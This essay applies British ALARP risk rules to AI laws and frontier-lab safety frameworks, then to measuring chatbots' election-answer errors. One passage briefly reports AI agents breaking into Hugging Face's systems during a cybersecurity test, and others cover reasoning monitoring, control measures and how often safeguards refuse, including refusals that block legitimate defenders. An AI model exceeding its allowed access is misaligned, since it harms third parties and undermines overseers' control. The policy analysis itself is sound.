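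The owner can't simply choose the cheapest of these options. *HID's approach to ALARP decisions*, HSE's instructions for inspectors of hazardous installations, says a duty-holder must adopt every option, or combination of options, that is reasonably practicable. HSE will not accept a less protective option on the grounds that it is much cheaper.

The owner also has to count any risk that a safeguard moves to other people. Storing a chemical in drums instead of one large tank makes a big release less likely to reach the neighbours, but workers then have to change the drums, and the added danger to them reduces the safeguard's benefit.

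### Comparing cost with benefit

If the answer is not obvious, the duty-holder may convert both sides to money, which requires a value for preventing a death. HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* used about £1 million in 2001, based on the government's figure for new roads. If 100,000 people would each pay £10 to remove a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying, together they would pay £1 million to prevent one expected death. The figure is not the value of any particular person's life. UKOPA adjusts HSE's figure for inflation to about £2.5 million in 2025.

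The *disproportion factor* is the number of times cost may exceed benefit before the excess counts as gross. A duty-holder may decline a safeguard only if

cost ÷ benefit > disproportion factor.

HSE has no formula for choosing the factor and notes that the courts have given no authoritative guidance on what should determine it. Inspectors of hazardous installations start from a factor of at least 1, and possibly 2, for risks close to the broadly acceptable band, and at least 10 for risks at the edge of the intolerable band. In between, they use professional judgement. If a safeguard would prevent £1,000 of expected harm, a company might be able to refuse to pay £2,500 for it when the risk is close to the broadly acceptable band, but could not refuse to pay £9,000 when the risk is close to the intolerable band.

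Other bodies use slightly different factors. Nuclear inspectors start from the ones HSE gave the Sizewell B power station inquiry in 1987, which were up to 3 for workers, 2 for low risks to the public and 10 for high ones. Rushton told the pipeline operators that the factor is rarely above about 30. Ireland's energy regulator requires a factor of at least 2, and a robust justification for anything below 10.

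An ordinary cost-benefit analysis always uses a factor of 1, so it rejects any safeguard that costs more than the harm it prevents. The British test starts from the presumption that the duty-holder will adopt the safeguard. UKOPA shows the difference with invented figures for a pipeline in a suburb. Patrolling it twice a week would cost an extra £2,700 a year and prevent 0.000264 expected casualties a year, which is £10.2 million per casualty, or 4.1 times the £2.5 million value of preventing one. Laying protective slabs over the pipe would cost 3.4 times the value of the harm prevented. An ordinary analysis would reject both measures, but under the factor of 10 that UKOPA recommends, the operator has not yet done enough.

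On a rural stretch, slabs cost 10.1 times their benefit. UKOPA calls this borderline and tells the operator to recheck its assumptions. Replacing the pipe with a thicker one costs 24.9 times its benefit, so the operator may decline.

The main objection to letting a safeguard's cost exceed its benefit is that the money could save more lives elsewhere. *Managing risks to the public*, the British government's guidance on appraising safety measures, recommends cost-benefit analysis partly to curb spending that the benefits do not justify. The Health and Safety Executive replies that it cannot ask whether a railway operator's money would do more good in the National Health Service, because that is a question for the government. If the operator did not buy the safeguard, the money would probably not go to a hospital. The objection is stronger when the company could spend the money on other safety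 work.

The result also depends on what the company counts as a cost. HSE's draft *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) Checklist* (2004) lets the company count the costs of installation, training, maintenance and production lost while it fits the safeguard. It excludes deluxe versions of the equipment and costs that fall on other people. Oil that stays in the ground during repairs to a platform does not count as lost production, because the company can sell it later. If lost production is a main reason for refusing the safeguard, the company should show that it could not do the work during a planned shutdown.

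The cost of a safety measure is what the company spends on it minus any money it saves. Suppose a £100,000 sprinkler system would prevent £20,000 of expected damage to the plant and £8,000 of expected harm to people. Its net cost is £80,000, which is 10 times the safety benefit. If the company added the £20,000 to the benefits instead, the ratio would be about 3.6. HSE permits this second method because the error favours safety.

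### The chemical plant

The 2004 checklist works through an example in which an explosion at a chemical plant would kill 20 people, seriously injure 40 and slightly injure 200. Analysts estimate the chance of such an explosion at 1 in 100,000 a year. The plant will run for 25 years, so the chance of an explosion in its lifetime is about 1 in 4,000.

HSE valued each death at £1.25 million, each major injury at £140,000 and each minor one at £11,000. The harm from one explosion is therefore

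(20 × £1,250,000) + (40 × £140,000) + (200 × £11,000) = £32.8 million.

Removing a 1 in 4,000 chance of this harm is worth £32.8 million ÷ 4,000, or £8,200. HSE thought a disproportion factor above 10 was unlikely here, so it might be reasonably practicable for the company to spend up to about £82,000 to eliminate the risk. The company would have to justify using a smaller factor. HSE later published a version of the checklist with different injury groupings and updated values, which give a benefit of £9,283 and a limit of about £93,000.

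The example leaves out *discounting*, which gives less weight to costs and benefits that come later. HSE's draft discounts future costs by at least 3.5 percent a year but future safety benefits by no more than 1.5 percent, because people value safety more as they grow richer. At these rates, preventing £1,000 of harm 25 years from now counts as about £690 today, while a £1,000 maintenance bill in the same year counts as about £420. This makes it harder to justify rejecting a safeguard whose costs come late.

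The frequency is the weakest number in the calculation. HSE's instructions to inspectors warn that such estimates may be wrong by a factor of ten or more, and the spending limit changes in proportion:

| Estimated frequency of the explosion | Benefit of eliminating it | Limit with a factor of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 a year | £820 | £8,200 |
| 1 in 100,000 a year | £8,200 | £82,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 a year | £82,000 | £820,000 |

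Suppose a safeguard that would eliminate the risk costs £400,000. At the central estimate, that is 49 times its benefit, so the company may refuse it. If explosions are ten times as frequent as estimated, the ratio falls to 4.9 and the company must pay for the safeguard.

If a company concludes that a safeguard is too expensive, HSE therefore expects a *sensitivity analysis*, which repeats the calculation with different inputs. Some inputs may be uncertain by a factor of three or more. Under the draft, a cost that exceeds the limit by less than this uncertainty is not a compelling reason to refuse, unless the company has already used the most cautious value. With a threefold uncertainty, a £200,000 safeguard for the plant would still be debatable, although its cost is well above £82,000.

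### Rare disasters

Before HSE had finished the checklist, a member of the pipeline operators' risk group called the plant example "trivial" in UKOPA's *Comments of HSE Papers on CBA in support of ALARP Decisions* (2004), because £82,000 would not be enough to reduce the risk significantly at most buildings, let alone eliminate it. The criticism is more credible because it came from an industry that would have to pay for a higher limit.

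The budget is small because the calculation multiplies the harm by its probability. It values eliminating a 1 in 100,000 annual chance of 20 deaths the same as eliminating a 1 in 10 million annual chance of 2,000 deaths. The Norwegian risk researcher Terje Aven has long objected that such averages hide how little the analysts may know. An estimate of 1 in 10 million for an accident that has never happened usually comes from a model, and a mistake in the model may be far more likely than the accident.

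Looking at one plant at a time also makes the danger seem remote. If a company has 200 such plants, each with a 1 in 4,000 chance of exploding over 25 years, the chance of at least one explosion in that time is about 5 percent. The same UKOPA member reported that their company had abandoned this kind of analysis, partly because it did not fit the cumulative risk to the corporation. The company replaced it with an approach that was stricter when the possible consequences were worse.

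A separate question is whether a regulator should give extra weight to large accidents. In *Criteria for Decisions on Acceptability of Major Fire and Explosion Hazards*, Rasbash found signs of an aversion to catastrophe in statistics on fatal fires. But a pattern in past deaths does not show how much more a company ought to pay to prevent 100 deaths in one accident than in 100 separate ones. The UKOPA member complained that HSE was adding such a weight without admitting it, by choosing a higher disproportion factor for accidents with many deaths. The plant with 20 deaths already had a factor of 10, so it was unclear what factor should apply to a disaster like the 1984 gas leak in Bhopal, India, which killed thousands.

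HSE's inspectors also had a screening tool that raised the number of deaths to the power of 1.4. An accident with 100 times as many deaths therefore counted about 630 times as much. In later guidance for major hazard sites, HSE preferred to use expected deaths without this weighting, because researchers had questioned it.

HSE's main reply to these criticisms is that the calculation cannot settle the matter alone. Under its draft checklist, a company cannot use the calculation to justify an intolerable risk, evidently poor engineering, or less protection than good practice gives. The owner of the chemical plant could not use the £82,000 limit to justify leaving out a standard pressure-relief valve. *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* states that HSE would not license the type of reactor used at Chernobyl, because under some conditions a loss of liquid cooling water speeds up the nuclear reaction.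 HSE objects to the design itself, however low the estimated failure rate.

The limit on societal risk is a second protection, but HSE has not always enforced it fully. The withdrawn guidance for major hazard sites says HSE's policy was not to enforce reductions in risks that were "purely societally based". Companies were to make low-cost or reasonably priced improvements voluntarily, and larger improvements might have to wait until the plant was replaced.

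HSE also applies the *precautionary principle*, under which scientific uncertainty is not a reason to postpone protection. It does so when it has good reason to believe that serious harm might occur, even if the chance is remote, and the evidence is too uncertain to evaluate the possible outcomes with confidence. Analysts then work from a credible bad scenario. For example, they may assume that a suspected carcinogen does cause cancer, and control it strictly. When uncertainty is large, inspectors expect a company to adopt measures that appear reasonable, even if it cannot calculate their benefit.

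All of these protections work by overriding the calculation or replacing its inputs. So a company that has shown only that a disaster is too unlikely to justify more spending has done only part of what HSE asks. Rushton, who supported the method, estimated that it justified perhaps one in ten plausible proposals. He credited it with "some limited improvement in risk", to which he added a question mark, and thought it might be more useful for communicating about risk.

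### Harms without an upper limit

The calculation fails in a different way when the harm has no clear maximum. Suppose a technology has a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of an accident that kills 20 people, and accidents that kill ten times as many people are only five times rarer. Over 25 years, at £1.25 million per death, preventing the smallest accident is worth £6,250, and the value doubles with each larger one. Preventing all of them, up to an accident that kills 2 billion people, is worth about £3.2 million. Half of that budget depends on the estimate that the largest accident happens once in 39 billion years, which nobody could check.

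The economist Martin Weitzman raised a similar problem for climate policy in 2009. If the probability of terrible outcomes falls too slowly as they get worse, the expected loss has no limit, and the result of a cost-benefit analysis depends on the worst outcome the analyst includes.

Feakins and colleagues discuss this problem for advanced AI. They write that if deploying a model carried even a negligible chance of an existential catastrophe, the severity in a standard risk assessment "would appear to be infinite". They propose easing the difficulty with ALARP, under which the person responsible for the risk might still deploy the system if limiting the risk further would be grossly disproportionate to the improvement.

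If the harm really is infinite, any reduction in its probability has an infinite benefit, and no finite cost can be disproportionate to that benefit. ALARP would then require the developer to adopt every safeguard that reduced the risk at all, including not deploying the model.

A finite value per death makes the calculation possible but not very informative. Eight billion deaths at £2.5 million each come to £20,000 trillion, without counting future generations. A safeguard that cut the probability of this outcome by one in a million would be worth £20 billion. If it cut the probability by one in a trillion, it would be worth £20,000. No test of an AI model can measure probabilities this small, so a developer could justify almost any budget by choosing the estimate.

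The bands do not settle the question either. An annual chance of human extinction above 1 in 10,000 would exceed HSE's limit for every member of the public, and would be unacceptable however much it cost to reduce. But a chance just under 1 in a million would put each person's risk in the broadly acceptable band, even though it amounts to almost 8,000 expected deaths a year.

HSE's limit on societal risk gives a far stricter answer. Its guidance for major hazard sites starts with a limit for accidents that kill 50 people, and requires an accident that kills ten times as many to be ten times as rare. By that rule, the maximum probability of an accident that kills eight billion people is about 1 in 800 billion a year. HSE designed the rule for industrial sites, and nobody could show that an AI system met such a limit.

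For hazards this uncertain, HSE's framework relies on precaution instead of the calculation. It calls for stricter safeguards as uncertainty grows, particularly where the harm would be irreversible or affect future generations. It requires regulators to consider a ban where an activity's benefits cannot justify its risks.

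## What AI laws and company frameworks ask for

Most AI rules are too new for courts to have interpreted them, so the answers to the four questions have to come from the texts. The questions are whether cost counts, whose resources set the limit, who must prove that enough was done, and whether any risk is too high to accept regardless of cost. Several texts leave at least one of these open, and the company then decides.

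### "As far as technically feasible"

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 has the strictest wording. Article 9 applies to *high-risk* systems, which include AI in products such as medical devices and AI that helps make decisions about people, for example by screening job applicants. The provider, usually the company that develops the system, must design and develop it to eliminate or reduce the identified risks "in as far as technically feasible". The provider must also control the risks it cannot eliminate and inform the organisations that use the system.

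Article 9 does not mention cost. Suppose a tool that sorts job applications wrongly rejects older applicants more often than younger ones, and the provider could halve the difference by paying specialists to relabel all its training data. Read literally, Article 9 requires this because it is technically feasible, even if it would cost more than the tool will ever earn. The European Commission's original 2021 proposal went further, using "as far as possible", the phrase that caused years of dispute over medical devices.

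Other provisions limit the duty. Article 9 covers only risks that the provider can "reasonably" mitigate or eliminate through design, development or technical information, and the Act requires providers to take account of the state of the art. The provider of the sorting tool could argue that relabelling at such a price is not reasonable. European courts will have to decide how far cost can limit the duty.

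Article 9 also allows only residual risk that "is judged to be acceptable", but it does not specify who judges this. For most of the sensitive uses, the provider checks its own compliance, and national authorities can overrule it later. If even the best feasible design leaves an unacceptable risk, the provider may not sell the system. The provider must also test the system against "probabilistic thresholds" set beforehand, so Article 9 requires numbers but lets the provider choose them. A few practices, such as certain kinds of social scoring, are illegal under the Act regardless of safeguards.

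These duties do not apply yet. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

### The EU's code for general-purpose models

Different rules cover the most capable general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. The AI Act requires their providers to "assess and mitigate" systemic risks, meaning very large harms that could spread through society, but it does not specify how far providers must reduce them. Companies can choose to show that they comply by following the Code of Practice of July 2025. A company that signs the Code must define tiers of risk for each kind of harm, explain which risks it accepts and why, allow a safety margin, and go ahead with a model only if it finds the risks acceptable.

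The code therefore forbids some risks outright, but each company sets its own limits. For example, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet the code and California's law, has three tiers for cyberattacks. In the lowest, a model gives about as much help as public sources or assists with known methods of attack. In the highest, it can break into many well-defended critical systems by itself. If the residual risk exceeds acceptable levels, OpenAI does not deploy the model until further measures "sufficiently minimize risk". It also records why it considers the risk acceptable and what could make that reasoning fail.

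The tiers describe what a model can do and include no figures for how likely or severe the harm would be, though OpenAI estimates both for cyberattacks, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and for loss of control over a model. OpenAI has not yet defined tiers for harmful manipulation, such as campaigns to influence elections. It calls its approach there "exploratory" and expects monitoring after release to work better than tests before it.

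### California, New York and Congress

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to follow it. The law does not require them to reduce risk to any particular level. The framework must describe, among other things, the developer's thresholds for dangerous capabilities and how it decides whether its safeguards are adequate. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. A developer may change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

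California's SB 53 requires a developer to follow its own framework, so a company has little to violate if the document that counts as its framework promises little. OpenAI has designated the *Frontier Governance Framework*. Its better-known promises are in a separate document, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which it uses partly for practices beyond what the law requires. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) similarly leaves California's requirements to separate compliance documents. The two companies' best-known promises may therefore fall outside the requirement to follow a framework, although SB 53 also prohibits materially misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk.

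California nearly adopted a stronger duty. SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. New York's legislature passed a similar ban in June 2025 as part of the RAISE Act. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act that December after lawmakers agreed to amendments that dropped the ban and brought the text close to California's current law. The amended Act takes effect in January 2027. A court applying the word "unreasonable" would probably have balanced the cost of precautions against the harm, as in negligence, but neither state now requires that comparison.

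Congress had passed no comparable law by early December 2026. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would bar companies from deploying the most advanced systems unless they join a federal testing programme. It does not specify how safe a system must be. Anthropic has also circulated a draft bill. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), the draft would let the government block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. This would put the burden of proof on the government, whereas a British employer must prove that it did enough. Any bill that Congress has not passed when its term ends in January 2027 will lapse.

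### OpenAI's "sufficiently minimize"

OpenAI promises in its *Preparedness Framework* not to deploy a highly capable model until its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. By its definition, harm is severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if it does economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. The April 2025 version tracks three areas in which a model could cause such harm: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. In each area, *High* capability significantly increases an existing danger, and *Critical* capability creates a new kind of danger.

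"Minimize" alone would suggest reducing the risk as far as possible. "Sufficiently" implies that OpenAI may stop earlier, but the framework does not define where. It sets no maximum probability of harm and no rule for weighing the downsides of another safeguard.

OpenAI uses a procedure instead of a number. Its staff write a Safeguards Report that lists the ways severe harm could come about, matches each with safeguards, and describes how well those safeguards work. They also assess the residual risk and note the limits of the evidence. For a model that can write cyberattacks, one entry might describe a criminal who tricks the model into helping. The matching safeguards could include training the model to refuse, filtering out dangerous answers, and checking the identity of users who want fuller access. For each safeguard, staff are supposed to choose how to measure its effectiveness and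 what level it must reach.

The report goes to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI's own leaders. The group can recommend deployment, ask for more tests, or find the safeguards insufficient and propose better ones. It tries to keep any further demands "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible", which is the closest the procedure comes to considering the burden of safeguards. OpenAI's leadership then decides, and a committee of the board oversees the decisions. Outside experts may test the safeguards or give an opinion, but only if OpenAI thinks the case warrants it.

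*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post on the site AI Lab Watch soon after the new framework was published, called its structure more sensible than the old one. But it objected that the parts on safeguards generally set no level of assurance, "so the PF isn't much of a commitment". If asked for a number like HSE's 1 in 10,000, OpenAI could fairly reply that nobody can estimate the probability of an AI-enabled catastrophe well enough to set a meaningful limit. That is a weaker reason for not publishing the level that each safeguard must reach, because OpenAI can measure how often a filter fails.

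OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives the public a summary of the internal Safeguards Report, but OpenAI withholds the full report because its details could help attackers. According to the summary, the Safety Advisory Group made a recommendation and OpenAI's leadership determined that the safeguards were sufficient.

The card also gives many test scores. For example, Astra refused 91.5 percent of deliberately deceptive requests for help with cyberattacks, compared with 59 percent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI ran this test without the additional filters that protect the released product. The scores are evidence that Astra is safer than Sol in this respect, but readers can't judge whether 91.5 percent is enough, because OpenAI published neither a required score nor a figure for the remaining chance of severe harm.

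### The promise to halt at "Critical"

The framework's strictest instruction applied to models with Critical capabilities. OpenAI was to "halt further development" until it had specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. It had not yet worked out that standard, as *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* also pointed out. OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model reached this level.

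Astra was the first model to reach this point. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that Astra was Critical for cybersecurity. OpenAI introduced stricter controls, such as isolated test environments, encryption of the model and monitoring of its reasoning, and paused only the Astra work that did not yet meet them.

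OpenAI had also paused some training for a different reason. During a cybersecurity test that summer, its AI agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra was not involved. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) reported a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, on the latest models the company meant to deploy. OpenAI's largest planned training run was still on hold, and many other tasks were waiting for the new controls.

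The same announcement reports that monitoring used roughly 20 percent as much computing power as the monitored models used to produce their output, which is an unusually concrete figure for the burden of a safeguard. Weighing that burden against the benefit would require figures like this, along with an estimate of the harm that the monitoring prevents.

OpenAI restarted the large training run on 28 August. On 1 September, its *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that Astra was Critical and declared that OpenAI's safeguards sufficiently minimized the risk. The company released the model two days later.

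OpenAI did not mention the halt clause in any of the three announcements. The most favourable reading is that the August and September controls were the missing Critical standard, so the clause no longer required a halt. Those controls were substantial, and by the release they included monitoring of all Astra's work with tools and behavioural tests that the model had to pass before OpenAI's staff could use it.

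But the framework required OpenAI to specify the standard before development continued, and some Astra work went ahead while the company was still defining its new requirements. According to the *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI treats a model as over a threshold when it cannot rule this out. That makes it hard to argue that the clause did not apply until OpenAI confirmed the rating on 1 September.

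The expected update is also hard to find. On 18 August OpenAI wrote that it would "evolve" the framework, but on 1 September it still linked to the announcement of the April 2025 version. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described the company's safeguards from research to release, including sandboxes, alignment tests and monitoring. In practice, instead of the halt, the company's advisory group and leadership judged one model, Astra, against the phrase "sufficiently minimize". Outsiders had no published Critical standard against which to check the result.

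### Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic used to promise to keep the risk from its own models acceptable whatever other developers did. The 2024 version of its policy committed the company not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. Version 3.0 replaced this approach on 24 February 2026, and version 3.4, from July, kept the new one.

Anthropic explains the change as a response to a collective action problem, in which parties acting separately get a worse result than they would by acting together. The danger to society depends on what every developer does. If a careful company paused to build safeguards while others continued, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace of development, and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research on leading models. Anthropic acknowledges that this situation "has not yet arisen" but thinks it is likely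 enough to prepare for.

The policy now separates Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. At higher capability levels, it recommends that developers make a strong argument that their models will not significantly increase the chance of catastrophe. Anthropic does not commit to meeting this standard alone, but it promises to publish a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report must describe the dangers, the safeguards and the remaining risk, and explain whether Anthropic believes the benefits to the world justify that risk. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, make the decision.

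A company can judge that benefits exceed risks without having minimized the risks. Suppose a model has benefits worth $10 billion and an expected harm of $1 billion, and a $50 million safeguard would halve that harm. The model passes a risk-benefit test without the safeguard, but the British test would require it because it costs a tenth of the harm it would prevent. Anthropic's policy requires a judgement only on the activity as a whole.

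One clause comes closer to the British approach. If Anthropic has strong evidence that a competitor uses a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost, it will make a "significant effort" to match the result, though it will not necessarily delay a model to do so. HSE treats recognised good practice similarly, but makes it compulsory.

When the new policy appeared, Chris Painter of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, told TIME he worried that without fixed thresholds the danger could rise gradually, without any one moment setting off an alarm. This was one of the main criticisms of the policy. But a fixed threshold works only if the company can tell when a model has crossed it, and this had become difficult. Two weeks before the new policy, Anthropic (2026) reported that it could rule out one threshold for Claude Opus 4.6 only through assessments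 "more subjective than we would like".

A weakness of the collective-action argument is that a promise to be careful regardless of competitors matters most when competitors are careless, which is when Anthropic has withdrawn it. The policy keeps a strict standard for two other situations. If Anthropic has a clear lead with a highly capable model, it will delay development until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If all its relevant competitors can make such arguments, it will match or exceed their overall level of protection. Neither promise applies when a less careful rival is close behind. Anthropic could have kept its old commitment and added an exception for that case, with conditions for using it, as OpenAI did.

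Anthropic now requires more disclosure, which counts in its favour. It must publish an assessment of the absolute risk even when its contribution to it looks small. At least one outside organisation must review any report that covers highly capable models and omits information important for judging the risk. The reviewers can disagree publicly but cannot stop a release.

### Google DeepMind's "acceptable level"

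The third version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025) defines *critical capability levels* at which a model could cause severe harm unless further safeguards are added. When a model reaches one, the company prepares a safety case and releases the model only if an internal governance body finds that the safeguards have reduced the risk to an acceptable level. Like OpenAI's framework, it gives no figure for "acceptable" and leaves the decision to company insiders.

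Google DeepMind also warns that whether it adopts its framework's measures may depend on what other developers do. It argues that some safeguards do society little good unless all relevant developers adopt them. For example, securing one company's model does not protect people from thieves who can steal an equally dangerous one from another company. The warning includes no conditions for when Google DeepMind would hold back a measure, so readers cannot predict when each one will apply.

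The table sets these texts against the four questions.

| Text | Does cost count? | Whose resources set the limit? | Who must show that enough was done? | Is any level forbidden? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 9 | Not mentioned, but the duty covers only risks the provider can "reasonably" reduce | Nobody's, because the limit is technical | The provider | Yes, any residual risk that is not acceptable |
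| EU Code of Practice | Left largely to the company's criteria | Not specified | The company, to the EU's AI Office | Yes, above the company's own limit |
| California and New York | Left to the company's framework | Not specified | The state, if it alleges that a company broke its own framework | No |
| OpenAI | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Staff, to the company's leadership | Deployment, until the risk is "sufficiently" minimized |
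| Anthropic | Benefits to the world count against risk | Not mentioned, except when matching a competitor | Staff, to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Not in general |
| Google DeepMind | No rule for weighing it | Not specified | Staff, to an internal governance body | Release, while the risk is above an "acceptable" level |

### Marginal risk

*Marginal risk* is the risk that one system adds to the risk other systems already pose. Suppose a new model can explain how to attack a water plant, but a model that anyone can download already explains it equally well. The new model's absolute risk may be high while its marginal risk is close to zero.

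Whether a model counts as adding risk depends on the baseline it is compared with. OpenAI defines High biological capability by comparison with the tools available in 2021, and Anthropic defines one of its thresholds for biological weapons by comparison with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023. Because these baselines are fixed, a model does not count as harmless just because other dangerous models have appeared since. California's law similarly excludes publicly accessible information from its definition of catastrophic risk only if the information is available from a source other than a large AI model, so a developer cannot claim the exclusion because a competitor's chatbot provides the same information.

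OpenAI's framework also has a clause with a moving baseline. If another developer releases a system with High or Critical capability and without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements in that area. It must first "rigorously confirm" that this has happened, and then meet three conditions:

1. OpenAI judges that lowering its requirements does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
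2. It publicly acknowledges the change.
3. It keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to support that claim.

Fortune (2025) pointed out that this was far from OpenAI's earlier position, which was not to release any model it rated above "medium" risk. Still, the conditions prevent OpenAI from relaxing its safeguards in secret or merely because it fears what a rival might do.

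However, the third condition still lets OpenAI weaken its safeguards a lot. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards stop 99 percent of dangerous requests and a rival's stop 90 percent. OpenAI could drop to 91 percent and still be more protective than the rival, although nine times as many dangerous requests would succeed on its own system. Only the first condition could prevent this, and OpenAI decides whether it has met that condition. If the rival then weakened its safeguards further, OpenAI could weaken its own again.

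OpenAI also considers other companies' models without invoking this clause. Its Safety Advisory Group includes the baseline risk from other developers' deployments in the evidence it uses to decide whether safeguards are sufficient. A rival's weak safeguards could therefore influence an ordinary release decision, to which the three conditions do not apply.

Anthropic limits the use of the marginal-risk argument mainly by changing who must approve it. If marginal risk plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the chief executive, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate governance body within Anthropic, must all approve the Risk Report. If the industry-wide risk is high and Anthropic relies partly on this argument, it must also compare its models and safeguards with competitors', explain how the comparison affected its decision, and set out the benefits of continuing. It must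 also describe what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. Unlike OpenAI's clause, the rule does not require Anthropic to stay safer than other developers.

The best argument for a relative baseline is that safeguards also hinder legitimate users. OpenAI tested Astra on building working demonstrations of software flaws, which defenders use to decide what to repair first. Astra completed 2.4 percent of the tasks with its ordinary safeguards and 92 percent with the looser settings that OpenAI offers to vetted defenders. If attackers could get the same help from another company's unprotected model, strict limits on Astra would barely slow them but would hinder defenders who lacked special access.

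The main argument against using marginal risk is that every company can do it at once. If five companies sell models that are equally useful to a terrorist, withdrawing one would not prevent an attack, because the terrorist would use another. Each company can therefore truthfully report a marginal risk of zero, although the attack would be impossible if all five withdrew their models. Anthropic's policy defines marginal risk by comparison with the risks "unavoidably posed by other AI systems", but those risks are avoidable if the other companies are only waiting for each other to act. Learned Hand rejected a similar excuse from the tug owners without radios.

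European railways show that a relative baseline can work. Under a principle known by its French initials, GAMAB, a new system must be at least as safe overall as comparable existing ones. It can be worse on one hazard if improvements on others make up for it. For example, a driverless metro may injure slightly more people at its doors if it prevents enough collisions.

Railway rules are much stricter about the baseline, though. Under the EU's 2013 regulation on railway risk assessment, a company may use an existing system for comparison only if that system has proved acceptably safe in use and would still qualify for approval. It must also have similar functions and operate under similar conditions. The standard tends to rise as new lines improve on old ones.

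OpenAI's clause has the opposite tendency, because it applies when a competitor's safeguards are worse than OpenAI's, and nobody has to find the competitor's system acceptable. Railway engineers also have decades of accident records, which they can use to estimate whether a new line is as safe as an old one. No such record exists for catastrophes caused by AI, so a developer that claims to add little risk is comparing two risks that nobody has measured. The claim is easier to accept when the baseline is a fixed date or a system that an independent body has approved.

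## Second step: define the failure and measure how often it happens

A developer that claims to have minimized a failure needs to know how often it still happens. "Harmful advice" is too vague to count, because two people reading the same answers would label different ones harmful. Before counting, the developer has to specify in writing what counts as a failure, how serious each kind is, what to divide the count by, and which system to test.

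Chatbots' answers to voters before the November 2026 U.S. midterms are a good example. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) reports a test by the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good. The nonprofit's contractor asked seven AI services common questions taken from Google's autocomplete suggestions. By late October it had collected about 152,000 answers about 63 close races.

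### Definition and severity

For questions about how to vote, the testers counted an answer as a failure if it gave outdated or inaccurate information. In an October sample, 13.9 percent of answers failed, including 5.9 percent with more serious failures that could make a voter miss a deadline, go on the wrong day or skip a required step.

This severity scale matters because a developer could halve its total errors by correcting only harmless ones, which wouldn't help anyone vote. If the polls close at 8 p.m., a voter who believes a chatbot that says 7 p.m. will merely arrive early, but one who believes a chatbot that says 9 p.m. may arrive too late to vote.

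The definition also has to cover questions that get no answer. Gardner reports that 32 percent of the responses to voting questions asked in Spanish were a refusal, an error or no answer, compared with 14 percent for the same questions in English. Suppose 100 Spanish questions produce 32 non-answers and 10 wrong answers. The failure rate is 10 percent of all questions, about 15 percent of the 68 answers given, or 42 percent of all questions if non-answers count as failures. Each figure could suit some purpose, but a developer that chooses after seeing the results can pick the lowest.

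### The unit of exposure

The *unit of exposure* is whatever the developer counts as one opportunity for failure, such as an answer, a conversation, or a month of one person's use. Suppose a chatbot gets 1 answer in 1,000 dangerously wrong, at random. A conversation with 20 answers has about a 2 percent chance of including a dangerous answer. Someone who has ten such conversations in a month has about an 18 percent chance of getting at least one.

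The best unit for a failure rate depends on how the harm happens. One answer with the wrong date can keep someone from voting, so a rate per answer makes sense. But a rate per answer wouldn't measure unhealthy attachment to a chatbot, which develops over weeks.

The developer must also choose which conversations to include when it calculates the failure rate. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) describes an analysis of 250,000 conversations from one week. About 0.51 percent of U.S. conversations in the company's consumer app were specifically about elections or voting. If one in ten of those had included a wrong answer, the failure would have affected about 0.05 percent of all conversations. A voter who asks the chatbot for help needs to know the one-in-ten figure, even though the failure seems negligible as a share of all conversations.

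Exposure can also change quickly. According to Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026), more than 5 percent of U.S. conversations on Election Day were about elections or voting, about ten times the earlier share. The share of all conversations containing a wrong answer about voting could therefore have risen about tenfold without any change in the model.

### The system boundary

A *system boundary* specifies which parts of a product the measurement includes. People may use a model through a consumer app, which can add web search, filters and standing instructions, or through another company's product built on the developer interface, which may lack some of them.

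In the voting test, Claude's answers on voting were wrong or outdated one time in three, Copilot's one in four and ChatGPT's one in ten. NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (November 2026) reported Anthropic's response that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface. The nonprofit replied that it got similar results on the web interface. If it did, using the developer interface does not explain Claude's high error rate. Separate error rates for the two interfaces would show whether the choice of interface mattered.

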